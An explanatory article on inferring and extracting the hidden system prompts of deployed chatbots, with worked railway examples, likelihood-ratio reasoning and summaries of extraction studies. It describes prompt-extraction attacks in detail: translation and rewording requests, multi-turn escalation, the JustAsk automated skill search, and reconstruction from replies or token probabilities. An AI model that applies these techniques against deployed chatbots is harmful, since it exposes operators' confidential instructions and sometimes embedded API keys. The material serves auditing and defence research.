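# Detecting hidden system prompts in deployed chatbots from the outside

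## What a system prompt is and what outsiders can observe

A system prompt is text that a provider or developer places before the user's messages to instruct the language model behind a chatbot. It might give the chatbot a name, supply today's date, limit the length of answers or forbid certain subjects. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it can run to thousands of words. Users normally see none of it, so a conversation appears to begin with their first message.

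Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them, while some have begun to publish part of the text. So when a chatbot behaves oddly, people outside the company often want to know whether hidden instructions are responsible. They do not have the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. They usually have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. Some use the public interface, which is a website or app. Others use the API, the programming interface through which developers call a model, usually with a system prompt of their own.

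### How a chatbot assembles its input

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers, and has no separate input for instructions. Before the model reads anything, software joins the instructions and messages into that sequence and adds special tokens that mark where each one starts and who it is from.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, documents this layout for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. In this format, the "system" message holds basics such as the model's identity and the date, while the "developer" message holds what most people would call the system prompt. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to system messages, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages, in that order.

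Suppose a fictional railway company, Norvale Rail, runs a chatbot on its website, and a returning customer types an eleven-word message. The model might receive the following, in this order.

| Piece | Who supplies it | Invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Norvale's developers | "fare_search: returns fares between two stations on a given date." |
| System prompt | Norvale's developers | "You are Norvale Rail's travel assistant. Today is Thursday 5 March. Answer in under 80 words. Do not recommend coach services." |
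| Memory | Software that summarises earlier chats | "This customer usually travels with a bicycle." |
| User's message | The customer | "What is the cheapest way to get to Harwick on Saturday?" |
| Retrieved document | The fare search | "Saturday to Harwick: 14.20 off-peak. Bicycles need a reservation." |
| Reminder | Norvale's software | "Mention the loyalty card when the customer asks about price." |

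The model first requests a fare search. The software runs the search and sends the result, which is the retrieved document, back to the model with all the earlier text. The customer then sees a reply that recommends the 14.20 train, suggests booking a space for the bicycle, mentions a loyalty card and leaves out a cheaper coach. The reply reads like the model's own advice, but the model's input also included five pieces of text that she never saw.

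In the API for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tool descriptions come first, then the system prompt, then the messages, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. To save computation, the servers can store their work on the opening of a prompt, but they can reuse it only while that opening stays identical byte for byte. Developers who want to change an instruction mid-conversation therefore have a reason to append a new system message instead of editing the earlier system prompt. Some of these added messages last for a single turn and then drop out of the input.

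Even a developer does not necessarily write everything that the model reads. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a request includes tools, the API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplied. Users of the Claude app have even less access to the full text. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) names six reminders that the company may send during a conversation, for instance when a classifier (a program that flags certain kinds of content) fires. Anthropic adds one of these, the reminder for long conversations, to the end of the user's message, so the input labelled as the user's can contain words that the user did not type.

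The published prompt also appears to be incomplete, judging by an exchange that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. This is the model's account of its own input, and Anthropic may not have confirmed it.

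Memory adds text that differs between users, so two people can type the same question into the same chatbot and unknowingly send the model different inputs. In 2025 Willison reported, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, that ChatGPT kept a summary of a user's past conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat. OpenAI has since reworked the feature, and its evaluation compares versions from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

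### What a few hidden sentences can change

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing the text of its system prompt, and the edit can take effect within minutes, whereas retraining the model requires running a training job and testing the result. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI updated its system prompt because this could reduce much of the harm quickly. xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok at least three times in one week of July 2025. A company that wanted to slant its chatbot's answers could do so just as quickly. OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, but outsiders who cannot see those messages have to trust the commitment or look for indirect evidence.

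*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) measured how a short hidden text can affect a model's bias. It tested six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by placing information about the user's identity in different parts of the input. The identities came from a list of 50 descriptors, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader", based on the categories that European data protection law specially protects. In four conditions, either the system prompt or the user's message gave the identity, by stating it outright or by hinting at it through tastes and habits. A fifth condition left the identity out.

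In the first experiment each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, for each of the 50 audiences. A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each description was. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the negative sentiment in a description of group *j* written for audience *i*, the bias for that group is the gap between its worst and its best treatment:

bias(*j*) = max over *i* of *s*(*i*, *j*) − min over *i* of *s*(*i*, *j*)

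Neumann and colleagues averaged this over all the groups and subtracted the user-message figure from the system-prompt figure. A positive result means descriptions varied more with the audience when the identity was in the system prompt. When the identity was stated, the differences were 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no difference (−0.003), so the paper's statement that system prompts produce more bias in all the models is slightly too strong. When the identity was hinted at rather than stated, the difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was negative (−0.041).

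When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message gave the same identity, the model wrote that centrists "typically occupy the middle ground of the political spectrum".

The system prompt named the audience and also told the model to answer in a way that stayed true to that identity, while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the descriptor. Wording and position changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects on the gap. It is still good evidence that two sentences in a system prompt can change what a model writes about third parties, which is what matters to an outsider trying to explain a strange answer.

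The second experiment tested decisions. Neumann and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, such as healthcare and disaster response, and had each model rank four cases by priority. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. In every model but Claude 3.5 Haiku, identities stated in the system prompt moved rankings further from the no-identity baseline than identities stated in the user's message. With hinted identities, the larger models showed the opposite, so the result for decisions is more mixed than the one for descriptions. All six models date from 2024 and now have successors, so the exact figures should not be applied to current chatbots.

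### The other layers that shape a reply

A chatbot's answers can change for reasons other than its system prompt. The provider also chooses the model version and sets the sampling parameters, chiefly the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next token and so how much answers vary between attempts. A separate output filter may block or alter a reply before the user sees it.

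In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the path from question to reply into nine layers: input handling, account and routing, the user's own context, the provider's instructions, sampling and reasoning settings, the serving machinery, the model weights, tools, and output processing. They compared seven chatbot systems with the matching APIs in the spring of 2026. They could hold some layers fixed, for example by sending identical plain text and turning tools off where the product allowed it. They could test the provider's instructions only roughly, using publicly circulated copies that might have been incomplete or out of date. They could not observe the serving machinery or the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights in use). Chatbot and API scores still differed after these precautions.

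What an investigator can see or control depends heavily on the route.

| Layer | Public interface | API | Open weights on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden unless the provider publishes it; users can at most add preferences | The developer writes one; the provider may add text around it | Fully visible and editable |
| Tools and retrieved documents | A few on/off switches; the wording stays hidden | The developer chooses the tools and describes their own | Fully visible and editable |
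| Memory | Users can often turn it off | None unless the developer adds it | None unless the operator adds it |
| Reminders | Hidden | The developer sees their own, but not any from the provider | Fully visible and editable |
| Model version | A product name in a menu | A version name, with no proof of the exact checkpoint | A fixed file |
| Sampling settings | Hidden | Partly adjustable | Fully adjustable |
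| Output filters | Visible only through their effects | Visible only through their effects | None unless the operator adds one |

The last column applies only to people who run the model themselves. If another company hosts the same open model, visitors to its website are using an endpoint (an address with whatever hidden configuration the host has given it), so the first column applies to them.

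Outsiders can learn less through the API than the API column suggests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns developers that a router or a server-side fallback can switch models without any instruction from their code. A larger problem is that an API call tests a different input from the one that users of the app send. Anthropic updates the prompt of its web and mobile apps from time to time, and according to its *System prompts*, those updates do not apply to the API. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that auditors mostly examine either the bare model or the finished product and overlook the components between them.

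### Five claims that are easy to run together

In the railway example, a regular customer notices that the chatbot no longer mentions that a coach to Harwick costs less than the train. She concludes that Norvale has told the chatbot not to mention coaches. Her conclusion contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

She can first check whether anything has changed. In February, she asked the chatbot the same question in 50 new chats, and 40 answers mentioned the coach. In March, only 3 of 50 do. That drop is too large to be chance, so she has established the *difference claim*, that the chatbot behaves differently at the two times, but not the *insertion claim*, that someone placed new hidden text in the model's input. Norvale may have moved to a newer model, or the coach timetable may have dropped out of the documents that the chatbot searches. Wang and colleagues likewise note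 that in real audits, researchers who cannot intervene on individual layers cannot tell whether a shift comes from a new checkpoint, revised instructions, some other component or a combination.

Suppose Norvale's website shows the number of input tokens, and the count for her question has risen by 30 since February, with the tools and her own settings unchanged. That is decent evidence of extra text. It doesn't settle the *content claim*, that the text says a particular thing, because a notice about engineering works could also take up 30 tokens.

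A former contractor then sends her a copy of the prompt from Norvale's servers, and it includes the sentence "Do not recommend coach services." The copy establishes what the prompt says but leaves open the *cause claim*, that the sentence produced the change she noticed. The timetable feed might have failed in the same week, and the sentence might have made no difference. Testing the cause claim would require running the same model with and without the sentence while keeping everything else fixed, which an outsider can usually only approximate.

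Even a clean result would not establish the *authorship claim*, that a particular person or organisation wrote or approved the text. A marketing director could have ordered the line, or an outside agency could have copied it from another client's chatbot. An employee could have added it without permission, which is the kind of explanation xAI has given for Grok. The model's replies would look the same in each case.

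An investigator need not establish the claims in this order. A prompt that has been in place since launch produces no change over time, and a genuine leaked copy can establish a prompt's content without statistics. But people who argue about hidden prompts often prove one of these claims and then assert a different one.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Most evidence about hidden prompts falls short of proof, so it helps to have a way of saying how far a given piece should move a reasonable person. The likelihood ratio does this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for that claim. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

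posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Before the contractor's message, say, the customer put the odds of a hidden line about coaches at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She asked the chatbot for its instructions, and it printed such a line. Suppose that a chatbot with the line in its prompt would print it 60% of the time, and that one without it would make up something similar 10% of the time. Then:

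1/4 × 0.60/0.10 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. The evidence has tripled her confidence, but considerable doubt remains. The 10% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. If the chatbot would make up such a line 30% of the time, perhaps because her question mentioned coaches, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability is only 33%.

The ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim, so the same evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another. The fall from 40 mentions to 3 has an enormous ratio for the difference claim, because an unchanged chatbot would almost never produce it. For the insertion claim, the ratio would be 2 if newly inserted text led to such a fall one time in five, and ordinary model updates and broken feeds did so one time in ten without it.

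Ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent of each other, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Answers to a repeated question are rarely independent in this way. If the customer asks for the instructions again and gets the same line, she cannot multiply by 6 a second time, because a model that made up the line once may well make it up again.

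## Recovering the text of a hidden prompt from a chatbot's replies

The railway customer got a line about coaches by asking the chatbot for its instructions. This is the simplest form of extraction, or getting a model to repeat or describe its system prompt. Extraction bears directly on the content claim because it gives an investigator sentences to read. If it fails, or if the chatbot accepts only preset questions, the investigator can try reconstruction, or inferring the prompt from ordinary answers. Reconstruction is harder for providers to block, but its results are less exact.

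### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, so it can copy or reword anything in either, as it does when asked to translate a letter or correct a paragraph. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the role markers in that sequence are conventions, not a built-in separation. A model has to learn in training to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and some models learn this badly.

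An instruction to keep the prompt secret is just more text in the same sequence, where it competes with the user's request for influence over the reply. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, examined this competition inside three small open models. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 extraction requests, which makes 200,000 cases per model, and measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token. For each case they computed

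defence attention ratio = *A*(def) / (*A*(def) + *A*(adv))

where *A*(def) is the average attention to the tokens of the defensive instruction and *A*(adv) the average attention to those of the extraction request. The ratio tended to be lower when extraction succeeded, and the gap was already there at the first token of the reply.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to how a model computes attention. The model scores how well each earlier token matches what it is about to generate, then converts the scores into weights with an exponential function, the softmax. The extraction request usually scores slightly higher than the defensive instruction because the model is answering the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3.6% of the request's tokens scored zero or higher, compared with 3.3% of the defensive instruction's. The softmax turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in attention.

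This shows that low attention to the defence is correlated with leaks, not that it causes them. Yang and colleagues also trained a short string of artificial tokens to restore attention to the defensive instruction, and leaks fell. But the training also rewarded refusals directly, so the experiment does not show whether low attention causes leaks.

### From handwritten requests to automated search

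A direct request still often works. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that 33 of the 41 commercial models they tested gave an account of their instructions after a single question inviting the model to describe itself.

A chatbot that refuses a direct request for its hidden prompt may still reveal it when the user asks for the text in another form, such as a translation or a structured file. One explanation is that safety training covers the familiar ways of asking for a prompt but does not always generalise to unfamiliar tasks that would also reveal it.

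A multi-turn conversation breaks the request into steps. The user starts with a harmless question, and each answer stays in the context, so the next question looks like a continuation. In one of Zheng and colleagues' runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex revealed its prompt only after eleven turns. In an automated search, a program writes the requests, scores the replies and selects what to try next, so nobody needs to know beforehand which approach works on a given model.

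*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) described prompt leaking as an attack on applications built on GPT-3. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito then designed queries that made models disclose their prompts. Two projects in 2024 made the work more systematic. Raccoon is a benchmark that replays a set of handwritten templates, while *PLeak* optimises its queries on a surrogate model that the attacker can run before sending them to the target. The researchers tested *PLeak* online only on Poe applications whose prompts were already public, so that they could check what they had recovered. A real attacker has no such copy to check against, which *PLeak* lists as an open difficulty.

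### How often extraction succeeds

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of real applications, using 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected extraction requests from open-source security communities and sent each one to each application ten times. Where they could reach the developers, they asked them to confirm that the output matched the prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers, reading separately, both accepted it. This second standard is weaker because a model can give the same made-up prompt repeatedly.

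By these rules, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked prompt content. The rate ranged from 81% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least resistant. Every leaked prompt exposed the application's task rules, and 1.6% of them contained access secrets such as API keys. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service.

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. The percentage alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because it excludes the applications that did not leak, but the counts do support it, at least against someone who makes many attempts. About 553 leaking applications had a defensive instruction. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak had one too, the leak rate among defended applications would be 553 / (553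 + 136), or 80%.

Earlier studies found similar rates. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots that users build on ChatGPT) were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

Their own project, Nevan, avoids the problem of unknown prompts by using a known secret. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code. Only an exact match counted as a capture, and a lucky guess is practically impossible because upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits allow about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes.

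The targets were 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one API. The agent captured the code from 296 of them, or 82%. It failed on 50, and the researchers excluded the other 17 because they could not test them with text. Asking for a French translation of the instructions revealed the code in 116 models, and asking for a simpler English version revealed it in 67 of those that remained. These numbers do not rank the techniques, because each technique was tried only on models where earlier ones had failed.

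After that, about 2,700 steered conversations with the hardest models produced only one capture. The 50 models whose prompts were not captured include Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7. The success rate for current flagship chatbots is therefore probably lower than for the catalogue as a whole.

Newer models are not always more resistant, however. GPT-5 and Hermes 3 405B, an open model from 2024, did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that a model that resisted their attempts may still reveal the code under others. Most of their attempts used a single message, and they did not count partial or encoded disclosures as successes.

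Nevan's case also differs from that of someone testing a finished product. The researchers wrote the system prompt themselves and reached the models through an API, so they did not test the filters and other layers around a public chatbot. A model may also treat a company's actual policies differently from a meaningless code. The experiment estimates how readily a model discloses text that is known to be in its prompt. In the railway example, this corresponds to the 60% in the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The experiment does not help estimate the 10% in the denominator, which is the chance that a chatbot without the line makes up something similar.

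### JustAsk, step by step

Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, a system that automates the choice of technique. It runs on a code agent, which is a language model that can execute programs and call other models.

1. Take a fixed set of 28 skills. Fourteen are single-message techniques, and fourteen are patterns that arrange such techniques over several turns.
2. Give each skill *s* a score, its upper confidence bound: UCB(*s*) = *r̄*(*s*) + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*(*s*)). Here *r̄*(*s*) is the share of attempts with that skill that succeeded, *n*(*s*) is the number of those attempts, *N* is the number of attempts with all skills, and *c* is √2.
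3. Pick the skill with the highest score. The agent writes a request or a series of requests in that style and sends it to the target.
4. Record 1 for success and 0 for failure. For targets whose prompt is unknown, success means that repeated attempts and different skills give sufficiently similar accounts.
5. Update the count and the success rate of the chosen skill.
6. Stop at the first success, or after 20 attempts.

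The formula comes from slot-machine problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payouts. The first term is higher for skills that have worked more often, and the second is higher for those that have been tried less. After ten attempts in a search, a skill that worked in two of four scores 0.5 + 1.41 × √(2.30/4) = 1.57. A skill that failed in its only attempt scores 0 + 1.41 × √(2.30/1) = 2.15, so the search tries the second skill again, because a single failure is little evidence.

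The published pseudocode does not quite produce this behaviour. The formula divides by zero for a skill with no attempts. The usual fix is to try every skill once, but that would take 28 attempts and the limit is 20. The loop also ends at the first success, so every success rate is zero until then and the formula favours the least-used skill. Unless the records carry over between targets, any real adaptation has to come from the agent's own reasoning about what to try.

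The selection rule hardly mattered for most targets, since extraction succeeded on the first attempt for 85% of the 41 models. The 12 closed-weight models took 4.8 turns on average, the 23 open-weight models 2.4, and the six community variants 1.3. Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41, but they graded only 2% of the recovered texts as verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. A model could produce text of that last kind without a hidden prompt.

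Tests with a known prompt are more informative. Zheng and colleagues gave four models the same 1,168-token prompt and each method three attempts. The scores are cosine similarities, which compare the meaning of two texts as represented by an embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers. A score of 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
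|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

Raccoon's fixed catalogue did far better than JustAsk on the two easier targets, about as well on Claude and slightly worse on GPT-4o. JustAsk's advantage is that its results vary less from model to model. It also improved with more attempts, rising from 0.76 with three to 0.89 with ten on Claude Sonnet 4, where an agent that made a plain request scored 0.80 however often it tried. Choosing skills at random reached 0.87 with ten attempts, so most of the gain came from trying different skills and only a little from the selection rule.

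The defence experiment tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, all newer models. With no defence, the average similarity between the recovered and the real prompt was 0.719. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, although Claude's score rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. An attack-aware defence, which listed the known techniques and gave instructions for recognising and answering each, lowered the average to 0.587, 18.4% below the undefended level.

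The similarity scale does not measure the quantity of text recovered, so an 18.4% drop in similarity does not mean that the attacker recovers 18.4% less of it. But the order of the results is plausible. A model is more likely to recognize the trick when its context describes it, while under a general ban it must infer that a translation or a summary also counts as disclosure.

A stronger defence is to replace the written system prompt with learned vectors, which leaves no readable text to copy. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one such method, SysVec, scored between 1.1 and 2.0 on a ten-point scale of how much prompt information leaked, compared with 5.3 to 7.1 for defences made of written instructions. But ordinary answers were less useful, scoring about 4 out of 10, compared with 6 to 7.6 with written defences. Most developers would probably not accept such a drop, though Yang and colleagues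 report that their own method, which adds a string of artificial tokens, gives similar protection with a smaller loss in usefulness.

### Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary answers

A system prompt affects every answer, so reconstruction works backwards from the answers to infer the prompt, even if the model never discloses it.

The earliest methods used the model's token probabilities rather than the text of its replies. Before a model picks its next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities contain information about all the preceding text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to turn these probabilities back into the prompt. It recovered 27% of test prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B, but handled only prompts of up to 64 tokens.

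Many APIs do not return the full list of next-token probabilities, but some let developers add a bonus to any token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the model's top choice shows how far its score was below the top score. A binary search finds that bonus, and repeating the search for each token recovers the list. This takes a very large number of queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

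Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a shortcut. A model computes all its token probabilities from one internal state *h*, a list of *D* numbers, where *D* is far smaller than the vocabulary. If *w*(*i*) is the fixed list of weights belonging to token *i*, then for any two tokens

log *p*(*i*) − log *p*(*j*) = (*w*(*i*) − *w*(*j*)) · *h*

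because the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels out. About *D* such differences therefore carry all the information in *h*. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this means roughly 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277. With the savings, Nazir and colleagues could use many steps of an answer instead of only the first, and exact recovery on a set of coding prompts for Llama 2 Chat rose from 17% to 60%. Someone using a chatbot's website sees no probabilities at all, so neither method is open to her.

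Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, showed how to recover a hidden prompt using only the text of a chatbot's replies. They had GPT-3.5 write about 25,000 system prompts based on the names and descriptions of real custom GPTs. For each prompt, they asked a chatbot running it four ordinary questions, such as when it would be useful, and collected 64 short answers. They then trained a small language model, output2prompt, to produce the prompt from the answers. Given 64 answers from an unknown chatbot, it writes the prompt that seems most likely to have produced them. Any user might ask these questions, so a filter that looks for extraction attempts has nothing to detect.

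The reconstructions come close to the original prompt in meaning but rarely in wording. On prompts of the kind it had trained on, output2prompt reached a cosine similarity of 98.1 out of 100, while its BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, was 36.8. On 29 real prompts from the GPT Store, the similarity was 89.9 and the BLEU score 6.4. GPT-4o judged 65.5% of those reconstructions likely to produce outputs similar to the original's. When Zheng and colleagues compared reconstructions with the known prompt, output2prompt scored between 0.36 and 0.67, below Raccoon and JustAsk on every model.

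Even the length of a reconstruction depends largely on the second model's training. Output2prompt was trained on prompts of around 200 tokens. Its reconstructions averaged 204 tokens for prompts averaging 433, and 173 tokens for prompts averaging 108, so some of the text in the latter reconstructions had no counterpart in the original. A later method, *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024), needs no training and only five answers, but it also depends on what those answers reveal.

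### Why several prompts fit the same answers

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats a model as a random function that turns a hidden prompt *x* into answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The investigator wants an inverse that turns the answers back into *x*, but different prompts can lead to the same answers. Suppose Norvale Rail's chatbot might be running any of these three instructions, and the customer asks it three questions.

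| Possible instruction | "What is the cheapest way to get to Harwick?" | "How do I get from Harwick station to the harbour?" | "Will the strike affect my train?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Do not recommend coach services." | The 14.20 train | A taxi | Some trains may not run |
| B. "Recommend only rail travel." | The 14.20 train | No rail service goes there | Some trains may not run |
| C. "Do not recommend coach services. If asked about the strike, say that trains are running normally." | The 14.20 train | A taxi | Trains are running normally |

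If the customer asks only the first question, she cannot tell the instructions apart, even after a thousand repetitions. Each answer is as probable under A as under B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds do not change. A reconstruction program given only those answers will print whichever instruction was most common in its training data, and its output will look as definite as if the answers had identified the instruction. The question about the harbour rules out B. But C, which contains the one sentence a journalist would want to know about, cannot be distinguished from A until somebody mentions the strike.

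Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case from their own work. A prompt tells the chatbot to act as a historical analyst, but to switch to a futuristic technologist if the user enters a certain keyword. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historical analyst instruction.

A reconstruction can therefore support the claim that a chatbot behaves as if it had certain instructions. That is enough to copy an application, the use Zhang and colleagues mainly have in mind, but not to quote a company's instructions. A reconstruction also gives little support to the insertion claim, since a model trained to avoid mentioning coaches would give the same answers with no hidden text.

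### Longer prompts and hidden output

Most of these methods were developed on prompts far shorter than those of commercial products. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes on GPT-4o, using 150 system prompts they assembled at five levels of complexity.

| Level | Typical length in tokens | Contents | Origin |
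|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role to play | Synthetic |
| 2 | 250 | A role, plus formatting rules or tools | Synthetic |
| 3 | 500 | Role, formatting, tools and multi-step logic | Synthetic |
| 4 | 600 | As level 3, plus defences against extraction | Synthetic |
| 5 | Over 4,000 | All of these, often repeated or nested | Collections of real-world prompts |

A baseline attack recovered less at each higher level, on all five measures of closeness to the original. The levels differ in structure, defences and origin as well as length, so any of these may have contributed. The tests of output2prompt isolated the effect of length better and also showed worse recovery for long prompts. The BLEU score fell from 36.7 for prompts averaging 192 tokens to 14.0 for those averaging 433, partly because the program had learned to write around 200 tokens.

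Li and colleagues also tested how well prompts can be recovered when a product hides part of the model's output. The model wrote its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, and a script deleted everything but the answer. Recovery became worse again, especially in sentence-level meaning. Many current agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) hide output in this way. Their users may see a click or a filled-in form but none of the text that led to it.

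ExtraHerO, Li and colleagues' method, recovers long prompts piece by piece. It starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, a workflow, an output format and a list of tools. It first recovers a rough version of the whole prompt, then works on each part separately, quoting what it has already found so that the next question looks like a continuation. After every reply, a second model compares the result with the template and suggests what to ask about next. The search stops when replies contain no new words. It restarts when replies contain many new words but the questions keep heading in the same direction, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot is making things up.

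Each method was scored by the share of the original prompt's key terms, such as tool names and rules, that appeared in the recovered text. On the chatbot prompts, ExtraHerO recovered 31% on average, with wide variation between prompts. The best older method recovered 20%, and output2prompt less than 1%. On six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77%, while the older methods mostly recovered nothing. The 4% score was for an agent with exceptionally long tool descriptions.

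In a separate test, a simple defensive instruction cut the share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered from 50% to 15%. Sentence-level similarity fell only from 81 to 73, so the recovered text still resembled the original in general meaning, though it lacked most of the details. The 6.0% drop that Zheng and colleagues measured for a simple defence may likewise understate the loss of detail.

These figures matter most to someone who searches a recovered prompt for a suspicious sentence and does not find it. Suppose that extraction recovers 31% of a long prompt and that the sentence is as likely to be recovered as the rest. The search will miss the sentence 69% of the time if it is in the prompt, and will always find nothing if it is not. A failed search therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.69, or about 1.4, in favour of the sentence's absence. An investigator who started with a 50% probability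 that the sentence existed would still put it at 41%.

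## Telling a recovered prompt from an invented one

A chatbot that prints a set of instructions may be copying them from its input or making them up. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about chatbots, so they can write a believable system prompt for almost any product. Even a model with no system prompt may respond to a request for its instructions by describing a helpful assistant that declines illegal requests. This invented prompt may still be a fair description of the model's training.

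A model can also recite another product's prompt. System Prompt Open (2026), an online gallery of recovered prompts run by the team behind JustAsk, reports that Qwen-2.5 sometimes began its answers with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt before correcting itself. Leaked prompts circulate online and can end up in training data. Text that an investigator correctly recognises as being in the style of a real system prompt may therefore come from a different chatbot's prompt.

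### Agreement between attempts

Without the real prompt to compare against, investigators mostly rely on repetition. Text copied from a prompt should come out much the same however they ask for it, while invented text should vary. Willison got the same result from several approaches to ChatGPT's study mode, a feature for learners, so he thought he had the real prompt. OpenAI had announced that custom system instructions power the feature, which was already good evidence that a hidden prompt existed. He needed the matching results only to support his claim about its contents.

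Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a trained estimate of confidence. They sent up to 105 differently worded requests to each test chatbot. They then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 16,000 examples, each of which joined the texts recovered from one chatbot in a random order. DeBERTa learned to predict what share of the real prompt's tokens the first text contained. For a new chatbot, the confidence in a recovered text *e*ᵢ is

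*P*(*e*ᵢ) = average over orderings π of *f*(*e*ᵢ | π(the other recovered texts))

where *f* is DeBERTa's prediction and the average covers eight random orderings. The method outputs the text with the highest *P*.

Zhang and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it contained at least 90% of the real prompt's tokens in the right order. Among guesses with a confidence of 90% or more, over 90% were correct on five models, and about 80% on a sixth, Alpaca-7B. These figures are good, but partly because the models leaked so easily. Someone who accepted every guess, whatever its confidence, would have been right about 95% of the time on Llama-2-chat-70B and about 68% of the time on Alpaca-7B. Moving from 68% to 80% raises the odds that a guess is correct from 2.1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

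Every chatbot in these controlled tests also had a system prompt. DeBERTa learned to tell accurate copies of a prompt from inaccurate ones, but its training data included no chatbots without a system prompt. Its precision therefore doesn't show how it would rate an invented prompt that a chatbot repeats consistently.

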